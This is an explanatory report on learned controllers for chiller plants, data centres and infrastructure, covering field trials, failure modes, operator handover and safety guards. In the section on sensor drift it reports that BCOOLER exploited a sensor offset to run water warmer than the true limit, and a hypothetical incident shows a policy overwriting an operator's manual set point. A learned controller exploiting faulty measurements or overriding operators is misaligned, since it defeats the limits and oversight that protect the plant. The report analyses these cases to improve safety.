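Suppose the limit on a water temperature is 7 °C and the average prediction for each of two candidates is 6.8 °C. The program keeps the one with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C and removes the one with 0.3 °C. Now suppose two remaining candidates have predicted powers of 200 ± 2 kW and 196 ± 10 kW. The program chooses the first, because 202 kW is less than 206 kW.

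BCOOLER explored in 5% of its decisions, or about 14 times in a full day of control. In those decisions, disagreement among the networks counted in an action's favour. The scores in the example would become 198 and 186, so the program would probably try the second action. It explored only with actions that the networks predicted would stay within limits.

The 15-minute prediction covers only three steps, whereas a switch in the two-chiller plant took 41 steps to produce a net benefit. BCOOLER would have had the same difficulty if its search had chosen how many chillers to run. Luo and colleagues left that decision to hand-written rules because no chiller was supposed to start and stop more than once every two hours. This avoids the difficulty, but any saving from running a different number of chillers then depends on the people who wrote the rules.

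### Daily retraining and the return to the baseline

Each day, the engineers retrained the networks on all the data collected so far, and the search then used the new predictions. A day of control adds only about 300 records. If a contractor cleans a chiller after BCOOLER has collected 30 days of data, the first day with the clean chiller makes up about 3% of the training set. The networks may therefore keep predicting the behaviour of a dirty chiller for some time, even though the policy is updated daily.

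The baseline controller, a set of hand-written rules from Trane, ran each plant by default. BCOOLER took over only when an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the baseline automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action. Either company could also stop BCOOLER by hand. Trane then had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could resume.

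Sometimes BCOOLER produced no action because conflicting limits ruled out every candidate. The facility managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down all their limits in advance. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to find the conflicts and relax some limits.

The baseline was a sensible fallback controller because it had already run the plant for months. However, the paper does not report how often control returned to it, which would help to estimate BCOOLER's reliability. These returns could also affect the measured savings. If most of them came in difficult hours, BCOOLER's results would leave out some of the hours in which it did worst.

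### The trial design and the savings

At each site, the two controllers alternated daily for three months. Luo and colleagues discarded data from the first two hours after each switch, when the previous controller's decisions could still affect the plant. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load, compared the controllers within each group, and weighted each comparison by the number of hours in the group.

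BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the baseline at one site and 13% less at the other. It kept measurements within their limits about as often as the baseline did. This is good evidence because alternating the controllers daily exposed both to nearly the same weather and gradual wear. Trane's rules were also a strong baseline, since the engineers had tuned them while preparing the sites.

The savings shrank in hot weather and at high load, probably because equipment near full capacity leaves a controller few choices. The average saving therefore depends on the weather during the trial. If a controller saves 14% in mild hours and 4% in hot ones, the average will be 12% in a trial with 80% mild hours and 7% in one with 30%. Luo and colleagues ran their trials between the warm and cool seasons and argue that the varied weather makes the results more likely to hold all year, but a plant in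 a hot climate would probably save less.

The energy figures also cover only the chiller plant. Warmer chilled water saves energy there but can make fans elsewhere in a building use more, so the saving for the whole building may have been smaller.

### A model that ignored its own actions

When Luo and colleagues first trained the networks on the baseline's records, the predictions often ignored the actions completely. A simple plant shows how this can happen. Suppose its power use in kW is

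P = 100 + 10T − 20s,

where T is the outdoor temperature and s is the chilled-water set point, both in °C. Each extra degree on the set point saves 20 kW. The baseline always uses colder water on hotter days, by the rule s = 17 − 0.4T. In its records, therefore,

P = 100 + 10T − 20(17 − 0.4T) = 18T − 240.

A model that learns P = 18T − 240 predicts every record perfectly without using the set point. On a 25 °C day, the baseline sets the set point to 7 °C and the plant uses 210 kW, as predicted. With a set point of 8 °C the plant would use 190 kW, but the model would still predict 210 kW.

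Engineers usually test a model's prediction error on records kept out of training. That test can't reveal this fault, because those records come from the same baseline and follow the same rule, so the error is zero there too. The fault matters only when a controller uses the model to compare actions. Every set point then appears equally good, and BCOOLER's penalty for disagreement would tend to favour familiar ones. The result would look like a local optimum near the baseline, although its cause is a lack of varied data.

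Luo and colleagues used sensitivity tests to expose the problem. They took a real record, changed only one part of the action, and checked how the prediction changed. In the simple plant, raising the set point by 1 °C should lower predicted power by 20 kW, but the faulty model would show no change. In one of the real tests, they changed the number of chillers from two to one. Cooling experts had told them that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy, and the records confirmed it, but the predictions of early models did not change.

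They eventually tested a few dozen such relationships and combined the results into one score:

score = average of |predicted change − expected change| / typical size of the change.

This score became the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new model. Luo and colleagues improved it by removing inputs that let the networks predict well without using the actions, which left 50 of 176 available measurements. They also used separate sets of inputs for different predictions. They accepted that these changes sometimes made ordinary prediction error worse.

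The networks still had not learned some relationships, including the effect of the number of condenser-water pumps, which use a lot of power. Luo and colleagues then trained only on data that BCOOLER itself had collected, although the baseline had produced about ten times as much data. BCOOLER's records contained many different actions in similar conditions, so the networks had a better chance of separating the actions' effects.

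Sensitivity tests cover only relationships that somebody thought to test, and the expected values come partly from the same baseline records. A model could also fail a test because it had correctly learned something the experts did not know. Even so, the tests are a much better check than prediction error for any value function used to choose between actions.

### Dirty equipment, drifting sensors and new software

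Luo and colleagues describe three ways their plants changed. Scale, dirt, corrosion and films of bacteria build up on a chiller's heat-exchange surfaces over months or years and reduce its efficiency. Cleaning the surfaces makes the efficiency jump back up. Temperature sensors drift, and their readings jump back when a technician recalibrates them. The software that turned BCOOLER's actions into equipment commands also changed several times during the trials.

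The engineers found the sensor drift by comparing two thermometers. When only one chiller runs, the thermometer at its outlet and the one on the shared supply pipe should show almost the same temperature. Over time the two readings moved apart, until a recalibration shifted them abruptly.

BCOOLER learned to make use of such errors. In some periods, the supply water could be no warmer than 45 °F (7.2 °C), and a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the one on the shared pipe. A set point of 45 °F therefore produced a shared reading of 43 °F, which was colder than necessary. BCOOLER chose 47 °F, which raised the shared reading to the limit and saved energy.

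If a technician corrects the chiller's sensor, a set point of 47 °F would put the supply water 2 °F over the limit. Luo and colleagues do not report such an incident, and the networks might detect the change from the two readings. But an operator should treat recalibration as a change to the plant, even though it makes the measurements more accurate.

### Why nobody knows which fix worked

BCOOLER's advantage over the baseline grew during the trial. Luo and colleagues suggest that more data, software fixes or cooler autumn weather could explain this. They list eight steps they took to improve the controller, including the sensitivity tests, the selection of inputs and the use of BCOOLER's own data, but could not measure the effect of any single one.

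Testing each measure separately would have required running BCOOLER with and without it for long enough to cover a range of weather and loads. A test of all eight would need ten controllers: the full version, the baseline, and eight versions with one measure missing. In a three-month trial, each would get about nine days. Matching those days by weather and load would leave very few hours to compare, and the plant would keep changing in the meantime. A simulator could have helped, but the researchers did not have an accurate one.

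The trials also did not include a frozen version of BCOOLER, so we can't tell how much of the energy saving depended on daily retraining. They do support the claim that the whole system saved energy.

### Later work in data centres

BCOOLER grew out of software that cooled Google's own data centres. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted Google's 2016 claim of a 40% cut in cooling energy for lacking peer review and reproducibility. The best-documented later trial took place in a commercial data centre in China, where Zhan, Zhu and colleagues controlled the fans and water valves of air-cooling units in two server rooms for more than 2,000 hours during 2024 (*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

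They trained their policies entirely on 15 to 20 months of the old controllers' records, the kind of data that had misled BCOOLER's networks. To compensate, they built knowledge of the room into the model, including which cooling units affect which sensors. They also required the model's predictions forward and backward in time to agree, and penalised the policy for straying too far from recorded actions. In tests on a small rig, the policy was less efficient without the time-consistency requirement. Engineers can retrain the policy every few months, much less often than BCOOLER was retrained.

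The data centre first let the controller run four cooling units per room, then six, and finally all ten or eleven. The table shows the cooling units' energy use as a percentage of the servers' energy use.

| Controller | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional PID | 4.3–4.4% | 6.0% |
| Learned policy, 4 units | 3.6–3.7% | 5.2% |
| Learned policy, 6 units | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Learned policy, all units | 3.4% | 4.9% |

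Zhan and colleagues report energy savings of 14 to 21% for the cooling units in the server rooms, with no temperature violations. Measured against the servers' consumption, the largest saving is only about one percentage point. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves further, which could move some of the work to the chillers that supply the cold water. Zhan and colleagues checked for this and found that the water temperature and pump speed stayed stable, but they did not include the chillers' energy in the comparison.

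The trial design is also weaker than BCOOLER's. The PID figures come from parts of two days in May, while the 21% saving comes from a single 24-hour run in November. In a longer test, the learned policy controlled four units in Room B for 14 days, and the units then returned to PID control for 14 days. The policy was more efficient at every server load, and its advantage grew as load rose, the opposite of BCOOLER's pattern. Comparing consecutive fortnights still matches conditions less closely than alternating the controllers daily.

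Controlling only part of a building can also make savings look larger than they are. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) simulates a controller that lowers the temperature in one quarter of a heated building. Costs there fall by 18%, but heat flows in from the other rooms, which then cost more to heat, so the whole building saves only about 1.5%. Zhan and colleagues' power figures appear to cover all the units in each room, including those still under PID control, which would avoid this error within the room.

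Meta trained its policy in a physics-based simulator. According to Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), the policy has controlled the airflow set point in a pilot region since 2021 and has cut fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average. By September 2024 the company was extending the method to its other existing data centres. Meta compares the policy's airflow with the set point from the old control logic but reports no trial with alternating controllers.

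Live trials remain a small part of the research. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, classified 28 control studies and found that 18 used only simulation, while five reached physical hardware or a working facility. They worked from abstracts, so the counts are approximate. Other publications from 2026 estimate possible savings. Penn State's *New software could cut cooling energy use by 25% in data centers* describes a learned controller built around a detailed simulation of the facility. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) uses records from 2023 to estimate that better settings would have saved between 13.4 and 82.1 MWh, a sixfold range that is a good reason to prefer live trials.

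### The case for model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) is the main alternative to a learned policy. It uses an explicit model f of how the plant's state x responds to an action u, and chooses a sequence of actions that will

minimise Σ cost(xₜ, uₜ), subject to xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ) and the plant's limits.

The controller carries out the first action, takes new measurements and plans again. With an accurate model and a long enough plan, it would find the better configuration in the two-chiller plant.

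An explicit model is also easier to inspect and correct. In the simple plant above, an engineer could read the effect of the set point from the number −20, without a sensitivity test. But an explicit model does not solve the problem of uninformative data. Engineers who fitted one to the baseline's records could still get P = 18T − 240.

Luo and colleagues preferred reinforcement learning partly because they believed that MPC needs a detailed physics-based model of every building, which is not always true. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes an MPC system that controlled fan speeds and water flow in a large commercial data centre. It used a simple linear model, learned from safe random changes to the controls with little or no prior knowledge of the plant.

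Equipment that is either on or off is a more serious difficulty, because the number of possible plans multiplies with every step. Guo, Coffman and Barooah (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of a District Cooling Energy Plant*, trained a policy for a simulated plant with several chillers and a cold-water tank, where planning in real time is hard. Once trained, the policy needed very little computation. It cut energy costs by about 8%, a saving they describe as comparable to published MPC results for similar plants.

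*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods in an occupied house in Indiana, where each controlled the heat pump for a month. MPC saved 18.1% of heating energy compared with a constant set point (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 30.9%), and reinforcement learning saved 20.9% (2.6 to 38.3%). The intervals overlap too much to tell which method saves more. Some of the saving from reinforcement learning may have come from providing less heat, because it kept the house cooler, which led to three complaints of discomfort.

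Reinforcement learning's advantage was in engineering time. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that another house would take about six days of work with reinforcement learning and nine with MPC. They also cite a comparison in a commercial test building, where a form of MPC saved just over 50% and reinforcement learning saved 48%. Failures in that building often came from communication errors rather than from either method.

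On a test rig of 22 servers, Zhan and colleagues' reinforcement-learning policy used less energy than MPC at low, medium and high load and never exceeded the temperature limit. But each run lasted only six hours, and they had designed one of the competing controllers.

On this evidence, an operator should not expect reinforcement learning to save more energy than a good MPC system. It makes most sense where a usable model would be expensive to build or planning would take too long. But if the learned policy performs badly, the operator may struggle to fix it because, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, there is no principled way to find out how to improve it. With MPC, an engineer can at least compare the model's predictions with what the plant did.

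## What operators see when a learned controller fails

Before anyone can fix a bad policy, an operator has to notice that something is wrong and trace it to the policy. Plant alarms respond to measurements such as temperature and pressure, and a learned controller can perform badly for months while all of these stay within their limits.

### Six failures and their symptoms

The responses below suit a cooling plant with a working fallback controller. A plant where switching controllers is itself risky would need different ones.

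| Failure | Usual cause | Visible sign | Ordinary fault that looks similar | First safe response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady waste | Training ended at a local optimum, or a new tariff favours another policy | High energy use, no alarm | Fouled condenser, faulty meter | Keep running and schedule a comparison with the baseline controller |
| Gradual loss of margin | Wear or sensor drift | Valves nearer the end of their travel, temperatures nearer a limit | Hot weather, heavier load | Move the set point away from the limit, then inspect the equipment |
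| Oscillating commands | Equipment responds more strongly than in training, or two controllers react to each other | Commands swing back and forth | Sticking valve, badly tuned PID loop | Switch to the fallback controller |
| Confident action outside the training range | Weather, load or equipment that training did not cover | An unusual command with no warning | Failed sensor, typing error | Block the command and switch to the fallback controller |
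| Delayed violation | The policy gives too little weight to later costs | A measurement crosses a limit hours after the decision responsible | Surge in demand, failed pump | Start spare capacity or reduce the load |
| Sudden change after an update | A new policy version, or other work done at the same time | Commands or energy use jump on the day of the update | Faulty maintenance | Switch to the fallback controller and check what else changed |

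Steady waste is the hardest of these to see. Operators usually notice it only when someone tries running the equipment differently, as in the two-chiller plant.

Operators can easily see an oscillation, but its cause is hard to identify from the temperature alone because two different valve problems produce a similar wave. Comparing the valve command with the flow helps distinguish them. If the valve's effect on the flow has become too large for the policy, the flow follows every command. If the valve is sticking, the flow doesn't respond to changes in the command for a while, then jumps.

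A neural network produces an action for any input, however unfamiliar, and a typical policy gives no warning when an input is unlike its training data. Suppose a policy trained on days between 10 and 30 °C has learned the rule s = 17 − 0.4T, where T is the outdoor temperature and s is the chilled-water set point. On a 40 °C day the rule gives 1 °C, close to freezing. Disagreement among BCOOLER's ten networks gave it some protection against such errors, which a single network would lack.

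Delayed violations mislead operators because the cause is an earlier command, not the latest one. Suppose a data hall needs 500 kW of cooling from noon until 18:00, but the chillers can supply only 400 kW in the afternoon heat. A tank of chilled water has to supply the other 100 kW, so it must hold 600 kWh of cooling at noon. If the policy stored only 400 kWh overnight, the tank runs out at 16:00. The operator then sees chillers at full output and a warming hall, which looks like a heatwave or a failed pump. Reversing the policy's latest command will not fix the problem, because the shortfall comes from storing too little overnight.

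If a controller fails after an update, restoring the previous version may not fix it. Engineers often install new software during planned maintenance, when a technician may also recalibrate sensors or clean a chiller. The old policy may then be wrong for the changed plant, as BCOOLER's could have been after a recalibration.

### Why diagnosis is hard

Feedback can hide a failing component. Suppose the cooling from a heat exchanger is proportional to its efficiency times its valve opening, and the plant needs half of what the clean exchanger can deliver, so the valve starts at 50%. When scale reduces the efficiency to 80% of its original value, the feedback loop opens the valve to 62.5%, and at 60% of the original efficiency it opens the valve to 83%. The water stays at 7 °C throughout. At 50% of the original efficiency the valve is fully open, and any further scale makes the water warmer.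 An operator who watches only the temperature sees a sudden failure, although the exchanger has been getting worse for months.

A learned policy can make the decline even harder to see than a single control loop does, because it may spread the compensation across the valve, pump speed and another chiller, so that no one signal shows a clear trend.

A guard, the fixed check that blocks or alters unsafe actions, can also hide a deteriorating policy. If the guard caps set points at 12 °C and the policy outputs 12.5 °C in May and 15 °C in July, the plant receives 12 °C both times. The plant behaves the same while the policy gets worse, and operators can detect the decline only from a log of the policy's original outputs.

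Sensor faults and policy faults can produce the same symptom. Suppose the policy chooses unusually cold water on a dry evening. The policy may be at fault, or it may be responding correctly to a humidity sensor that reads too high. Engineers can test this by running a copy of the policy on that evening's measurements, with the humidity taken from a nearby weather station. If the copy chooses a normal set point, the sensor is probably at fault. With a continual learner, engineers would also need the policy's parameters from that evening, which the next update will have overwritten unless somebody saved them.

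Another natural test is to switch to the fallback controller and see whether the trouble stops. This is a good way to protect the plant but an unreliable way to find the cause. In the earlier valve example, the frozen policy u = −x became unstable when the valve's effect b rose from 1 to 2.2. A gentler fallback controller, u = −0.5x, would give

x′ = (1.1 − 2.2 × 0.5)x = 0,

so it would remove each deviation in one step. The operator would probably conclude that the policy was faulty and the plant healthy, when in fact the valve had more than doubled in strength.

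### A hypothetical incident in a data hall

The following incident is hypothetical. A frozen policy has chosen the chilled-water set point for a data hall every five minutes for a year, keeping the reading on its own temperature sensor at about 25 °C. Separate sensors trigger an alarm at 27 °C. The fallback controller does not use the policy's sensor; it sets the water to 7 °C and starts a spare chiller, which takes 15 minutes to reach full output.

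| Time | Actual hall temperature | Policy's sensor | Water set point | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | 25.0 °C | 25.0 °C | 9.0 °C | The policy's sensor starts to drift |
| 13 July | 26.5 °C | 25.0 °C | 10.5 °C | The sensor now reads 1.5 °C low |
| 14 July, 13:40 | 26.5 °C | 25.0 °C | 10.5 °C | A large computing job starts and the hall warms by 0.05 °C a minute |
| 13:50 | 27.0 °C | 25.5 °C | 10.5 °C | First alarm; the operator suspects the alarm sensor |
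| 14:00 | 27.5 °C | 26.0 °C | 7.0 °C | A second sensor confirms the alarm; the operator types in 7 °C |
| 14:05 | 27.75 °C | 26.25 °C | 10.0 °C | The policy's next decision overwrites the operator's entry |
| 14:15 | 28.25 °C | 26.75 °C | 7.0 °C | The operator notices and switches to the fallback controller |
| 14:30 | 29.0 °C | 27.5 °C | 7.0 °C | The spare chiller reaches full output and the temperature peaks |
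| 15:30 | 27.0 °C | 25.5 °C | 7.0 °C | The hall is back at the alarm limit and still cooling |

The first visible sign was good news. Warmer water takes less energy to produce, so the June energy report would have shown a saving.

The drift also left much less time to respond. The hall reached the alarm limit in ten minutes. With an accurate sensor, it would have started the afternoon at 25 °C and taken 40 minutes to reach the limit at the same rate of warming.

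Another 25 minutes passed between the first alarm and the handover, which added 1.25 °C to the peak. The operator's mistakes were understandable. The policy had worked for a year, so its sensor seemed more trustworthy than the one raising the alarm. Typing in a set point had always worked before the policy was installed, and the screen didn't show that the policy would replace the entry five minutes later. Switching to the fallback controller at 13:50, before working out which sensor was right, would have kept the peak to about 27.75 °C.

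### Taking over in a simulated control room

There seem to be no published measurements of how operators respond when a learned controller fails on live infrastructure. The nearest evidence comes from simulated control rooms in which conventional automation fails.

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used a simulator of a formaldehyde plant. They recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and divided them equally into four groups. The first group had a basic alarm display and paper procedures. The second also had a system that prioritised important alarms. The third had that system and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both plus AI software that detected faults early and listed recovery steps. They analysed data from 87 participants.

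Each participant dealt with three faults. In the two simpler ones, which affected the pressure in a methanol tank, people with AI advice reacted and recovered significantly faster than those with only prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures. The third fault set off a flood of alarms, and participants had to keep a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a colleague in the field repaired the cooling. The AI advice made no significant difference to how many people failed this task. Its only significant effect was that people acknowledged more alarms.

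With only 21 people in each of these two groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The result is still discouraging, because operators most need help during an alarm flood. Prioritising the alarms, a much simpler aid, did reduce failures during the flood (p = 0.034). This result is also tentative, because Amazu and colleagues ran 31 tests between the groups with and without prioritisation, and one or two of them would probably produce a p-value that low by chance.

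### Overreliance on advice

An operator relies too much on a controller if they accept its actions when they have good reason not to. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) provides some indirect evidence of this. The study used the same simulator with 47 participants, and some of the advice came from a reinforcement-learning policy. Eye tracking showed that participants who had the advice concentrated on it more than on the written procedures, and these participants also reported a lower workload.

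It is unclear how the advice affected operators' understanding of the plant. Abbas and colleagues report in their abstract that it increased situational awareness, but in their results section that awareness was lower. Their performance results also conflict with those in the later paper by Amazu and colleagues. Abbas and colleagues found better overall performance without the advice when they averaged the three faults, whereas Amazu and colleagues found better performance with it in the two simpler faults. The papers come from the same team and may share participants, so they are not two independent experiments.

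Neither result measures overreliance directly. Abbas and colleagues treated the policy's advice as optimal throughout, so following it closely was correct. A proper test would include some wrong advice and count how many people followed it.

One possible remedy is to offer operators a choice. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in the control room of a transmission grid. GridOptions presents several plans for relieving an overloaded line, with evidence for and against each, and leaves the decision to the operators. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that this makes operators less likely to rely on the tool too much or to ignore good advice. Their claim seems plausible, because operators have to think about the grid to choose a plan,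 but the paper gives no measurements. GridOptions uses optimisation rather than a learned policy, and the approach would not suit a controller that acts every five minutes without operator approval.

Their framework is part of AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic control. By September 2025 the project had defined 62 performance measures, 12 test scenarios and ways to assess operators' workload and trust, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world Network operation*. That progress report contains no results from operators, but the project runs until March 2027 and may still produce them.

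### Workload, lost skill and unclear control

Automation can also move work from one person to another. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this in a simulation of the Dutch railway around Schiphol Airport. The participants were seven train drivers, 13 traffic controllers (who set routes) and six network controllers (who reschedule and cancel trains). Each team first handled delays and a disruption with today's trains. After lunch, they repeated the same scenarios with trains that drove themselves under a driver's supervision, using conventional rather than learned automation.

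Average workload rose from 3.0 to 3.6 on a seven-point scale. In the delay scenario, it rose from 2.8 to 3.6 for traffic controllers and from 2.2 to 3.3 for network controllers, though only four or five network controllers gave ratings. Participants said the second round was easier because they already knew the scenarios, so the true increase may be larger. But tiredness and an unfamiliar display may have raised the later ratings.

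Much of the extra work came from a mismatch between the automation and existing procedures. Traffic controllers normally resolve delays locally, but the automated trains followed the planned times, so a network controller had to change the plan instead. A learned controller could cause similar confusion in a plant if operators were unsure whether to correct the valve, the set point or the policy's limits.

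Trust in automation fell from 3.5 to 3.2 on a five-point scale (p = 0.045). Lower trust is appropriate here, because the controllers judged the system unfit for operational use in its current form. Technical problems interrupted some runs, so Dressler and colleagues did not measure how well people performed. They also could not simulate an accident or emergency, so the study does not show how well a driver or controller would take over in one.

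The drivers expected automation to make them bored, less attentive and less skilled. They wanted the display to show what the automation was about to do, such as when it would start braking, because they might be held responsible for its errors. An operator in the hypothetical data hall would have needed much the same information.

The evidence on skill loss here consists of expectations, not measurements, but operators can lose a lot of practice. At the ENEOS distillation column, operators adjusting the valves by hand every 15 minutes made about 35,000 rounds of adjustment a year, shared among the shifts. An operator who joined after the learned policy took over may have made almost none, and would probably have to make their first ones after the policy had failed.

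### Handover when little time is left

A controller that compensates for a fault until it reaches its limit will hand over the plant when the operator has little room to correct the fault. In the heat-exchanger example, the valve is already fully open when the water starts to warm, so the operator can't cool the water by opening it further.

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) explains that British trainee air traffic controllers must try to keep aircraft safely separated even if nobody issues another instruction. For example, a controller does not let two aircraft converge at the same height and rely on turning one of them later. This technique makes handover safer, and designers could apply it to a cooling plant by requiring that the hall stay within its limits for, say, 30 minutes if the policy stops and its last commands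 remain in force. The plant would use somewhat more energy, because the policy could not run as close to the limits.

Earlier warnings would help too. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposal for grid software that alerts the operator in advance when it has low confidence in its actions. This would work well for difficulties the software can detect, but it would not help with a policy whose confidence stays high outside its training range, or with the drifting sensor in the data hall.

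Researchers have also tried adjusting the automation to the operator. The Technical University of Madrid (UPM) reports that software that predicts air traffic controllers' mental state improved workload, stress and fatigue in small simulations. The work is at a very early stage, and the announcement gives no figures.

### The public incident record

There appears to be no public report of a learned controller of the kind described here causing an accident or outage on live infrastructure. The documented problems are minor and come from trials. They include three complaints of discomfort in an Indiana house and the occasions when BCOOLER's limits ruled out every available action.

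An absence of public incident reports is weak evidence of safety, partly because few learned controllers have been deployed. Carvell and colleagues state that no system in operation automates air traffic controllers' decisions, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe AI-based decision support in grid control rooms as in its infancy. As an illustration, 50 learned controllers running for two years each would accumulate 100 controller-years of operation. If incidents occur independently at a constant rate, seeing none in that time would still be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate of up to about three incidents per 100 controller-years. If only one incident in five became public, that upper limit would be about 15.

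Public reporting of these failures is probably very incomplete. RISI, a public database of industrial control incidents, includes a computer fault that broke seven water mains in the United States in 2009. But it was last updated in January 2015, seven years before the learned policy at ENEOS first ran, and its managers have put updates on hold. Many failures would never count as incidents. For example, a policy may waste energy without harming anyone, and a successful switch to a fallback controller may appear only in the plant's own logs. The public accounts of ENEOS, Fadhili and BCOOLER do not cover how often such switches happened.

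Operators might not trace even a serious event to the policy. If a compressor trips on high pressure, the log will normally record the pressure and the trip. Someone would have to examine the policy's earlier set points to discover that those settings had brought the compressor close to its limit.

The existing record also comes largely from closely supervised projects, with engineers on hand and a conventional controller ready to take over. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, expect AI to gradually replace human labour in American infrastructure and leave people fewer opportunities to intervene. If they are right, later deployments will have less of the supervision that may have prevented problems in the early ones.

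## Guards that check each action before it takes effect

In the hypothetical data hall, 25 minutes passed between the first alarm and the handover to the fallback controller. A guard can respond within a single control step. Engineers can also add a guard to a neural network without knowing how the network produces its outputs.

### Six kinds of guard

| Guard | Inputs | Decision rule | Guarantee | Assumptions |
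|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action masking | Current state, list of actions | Remove forbidden actions before the policy chooses | The policy never picks a forbidden action | The rules cover every dangerous action and leave at least one safe one |
| Clipping | Proposed value, fixed bounds | Move a value outside the bounds to the nearest bound | The command stays within the bounds | Every value within the bounds is safe in every state |
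| Simulating shield | Measurements, proposed action, model | Predict the result and replace the action if it breaks a limit | No predicted violation during the simulated period | The model is accurate and the replacement is safe |
| Control barrier function | Measurements, proposed action, model, formula for the remaining margin | Alter the action if it would use up the margin too fast | A plant that starts within the limit stays within it | The model is accurate and the equipment is strong enough |
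| Predictive safety filter | Measurements, proposed action, model, forecasts | Accept the action only if a safe sequence of later actions would still exist | A safe plan is always available | The model is accurate for the whole plan, which ends in a state the plant can safely hold |
| Simplex | Measurements, a trusted controller, the states it can recover from | Switch to the trusted controller before the plant leaves those states | The trusted controller can always recover the plant | Engineers know those states, and the switch works in time |

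Masking and clipping can produce different actions under the same rule. Suppose a policy picks a whole-degree set point between 6 and 12 °C, and operators forbid anything above 10 °C. If the policy ranks 12 °C highest, clipping gives 10 °C. Masking gives the highest-ranked option that is still allowed, which might be 7 °C.

Neither method predicts what the action will do, so 10 °C passes whether the hall is cool or close to overheating. A simulating shield does predict this, and can then replace an unsafe action with a fixed safe one or move it to the nearest safe action (projection). In the benchmarks of *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), replacement performed better than projection or masking. According to the survey, projection also puts the action at the edge of the safe set, where a small numerical error can make it unsafe. The survey suggests moving the action some distance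 inside the set.

A shield that simulates only one step misses harm that takes many steps to appear. In the earlier example of the chilled-water tank, the hall needed 600 kWh in storage by noon, but storing too little overnight broke no limit until 16:00. A predictive safety filter can catch this because it checks that each action leaves a workable plan. If the chillers can store 100 kWh an hour, the filter lets the policy leave the tank empty until 06:00, then makes it store at the full rate because any further delay would leave too little time. When the filter rejects an action, it can use the next step of the plan it found at the previous check, so a safe plan at one step provides one for the next. However, the filter needs a good forecast of the afternoon's heat by 06:00.

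Simplex requires knowledge of what the trusted controller can do, but no model of the learned policy. In the data hall, the fallback controller took 15 minutes to reach full output while the hall warmed by 0.05 °C a minute. Simplex must switch to the fallback by 26.25 °C to keep the hall below 27 °C. If the check runs only every five minutes, the threshold has to be 26 °C, which is just 1 °C above normal. This arrangement would protect the hall from almost any fault in the policy, but not from the drifting sensor if the switch relied on that sensor.

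### A barrier for a hall with a 27 °C limit

A small model shows how a control barrier function works and how it can fail. Let x be the hall's temperature in °C and u the amount of cooling. At each step,

x′ = x + 0.5 − 0.4u.

The servers add 0.5 °C and each unit of cooling removes 0.4 °C. The margin is h = 27 − x, and the rule is that the plant may use at most 40% of it per step:

h′ ≥ 0.6h.

If the plant follows this rule, the margin can shrink forever without reaching zero. Substituting the model into the rule gives the least cooling that the guard accepts:

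u ≥ 1.25 − h.

At 26.5 °C the margin is 0.5 °C, so the guard requires u of at least 0.75. If the policy proposes 0.3, the guard raises it to 0.75 and the hall warms to 26.7 °C. The guard does not change a proposed value of 1.

Suppose fouling has cut the true cooling coefficient from 0.4 to 0.2, but the guard still uses 0.4. With u = 0.75, the next temperature is 26.85 °C, still within the limit. At the next step, the guard accepts u = 1.1, and the hall reaches 27.13 °C. Cooling of 1.75 would have held it at exactly 27 °C, so the guard approved an avoidable violation. If the policy keeps proposing as little cooling as the guard accepts, the temperature eventually settles at 28.25 °C.

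Engineers could design the guard for the fouled plant from the start. It would then require u ≥ 2.5 − 2h, which is 1.5 at 26.5 °C, twice as much as before. While the equipment is clean, it would stop the hall from settling above about 26.4 °C, so the operator would give up about 0.6 °C of the permitted range to cover a fault that may never occur.

Even an accurate guard can't stop the hall from warming if the plant has too little cooling capacity. The fouled plant needs u = 2.5 to balance the heat from the servers. If the maximum is u = 2, the hall warms by at least 0.1 °C per step, and the operator has to start another chiller or move computing jobs elsewhere.

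### From a simulator to Interstate 24

The fullest public account of guards around a live learned policy comes from Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team led by Vanderbilt University used a learned policy to set the speed limits shown on 67 overhead gantries along a 17-mile stretch. The limits can change every 30 seconds.

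They trained it in a traffic simulator, on seven miles of the westbound road with eight speed-limit controllers upstream of a busy on-ramp. Heavy traffic built up a queue during the first simulated hour, and lighter traffic let the queue clear during the second. They assumed only 5% of drivers would choose to obey the signs, although those drivers also slow the cars behind them.

All the controllers use copies of one neural network. Each copy receives the traffic speed and density from its own sensor and the next one upstream, plus the limit on the next sign downstream. It then sets its own sign's limit to 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The reward penalises high limits in congestion, favours a gradual reduction in speed ahead of a queue, and favours high limits on a clear road. The limits are set in order, starting with the sign furthest downstream.

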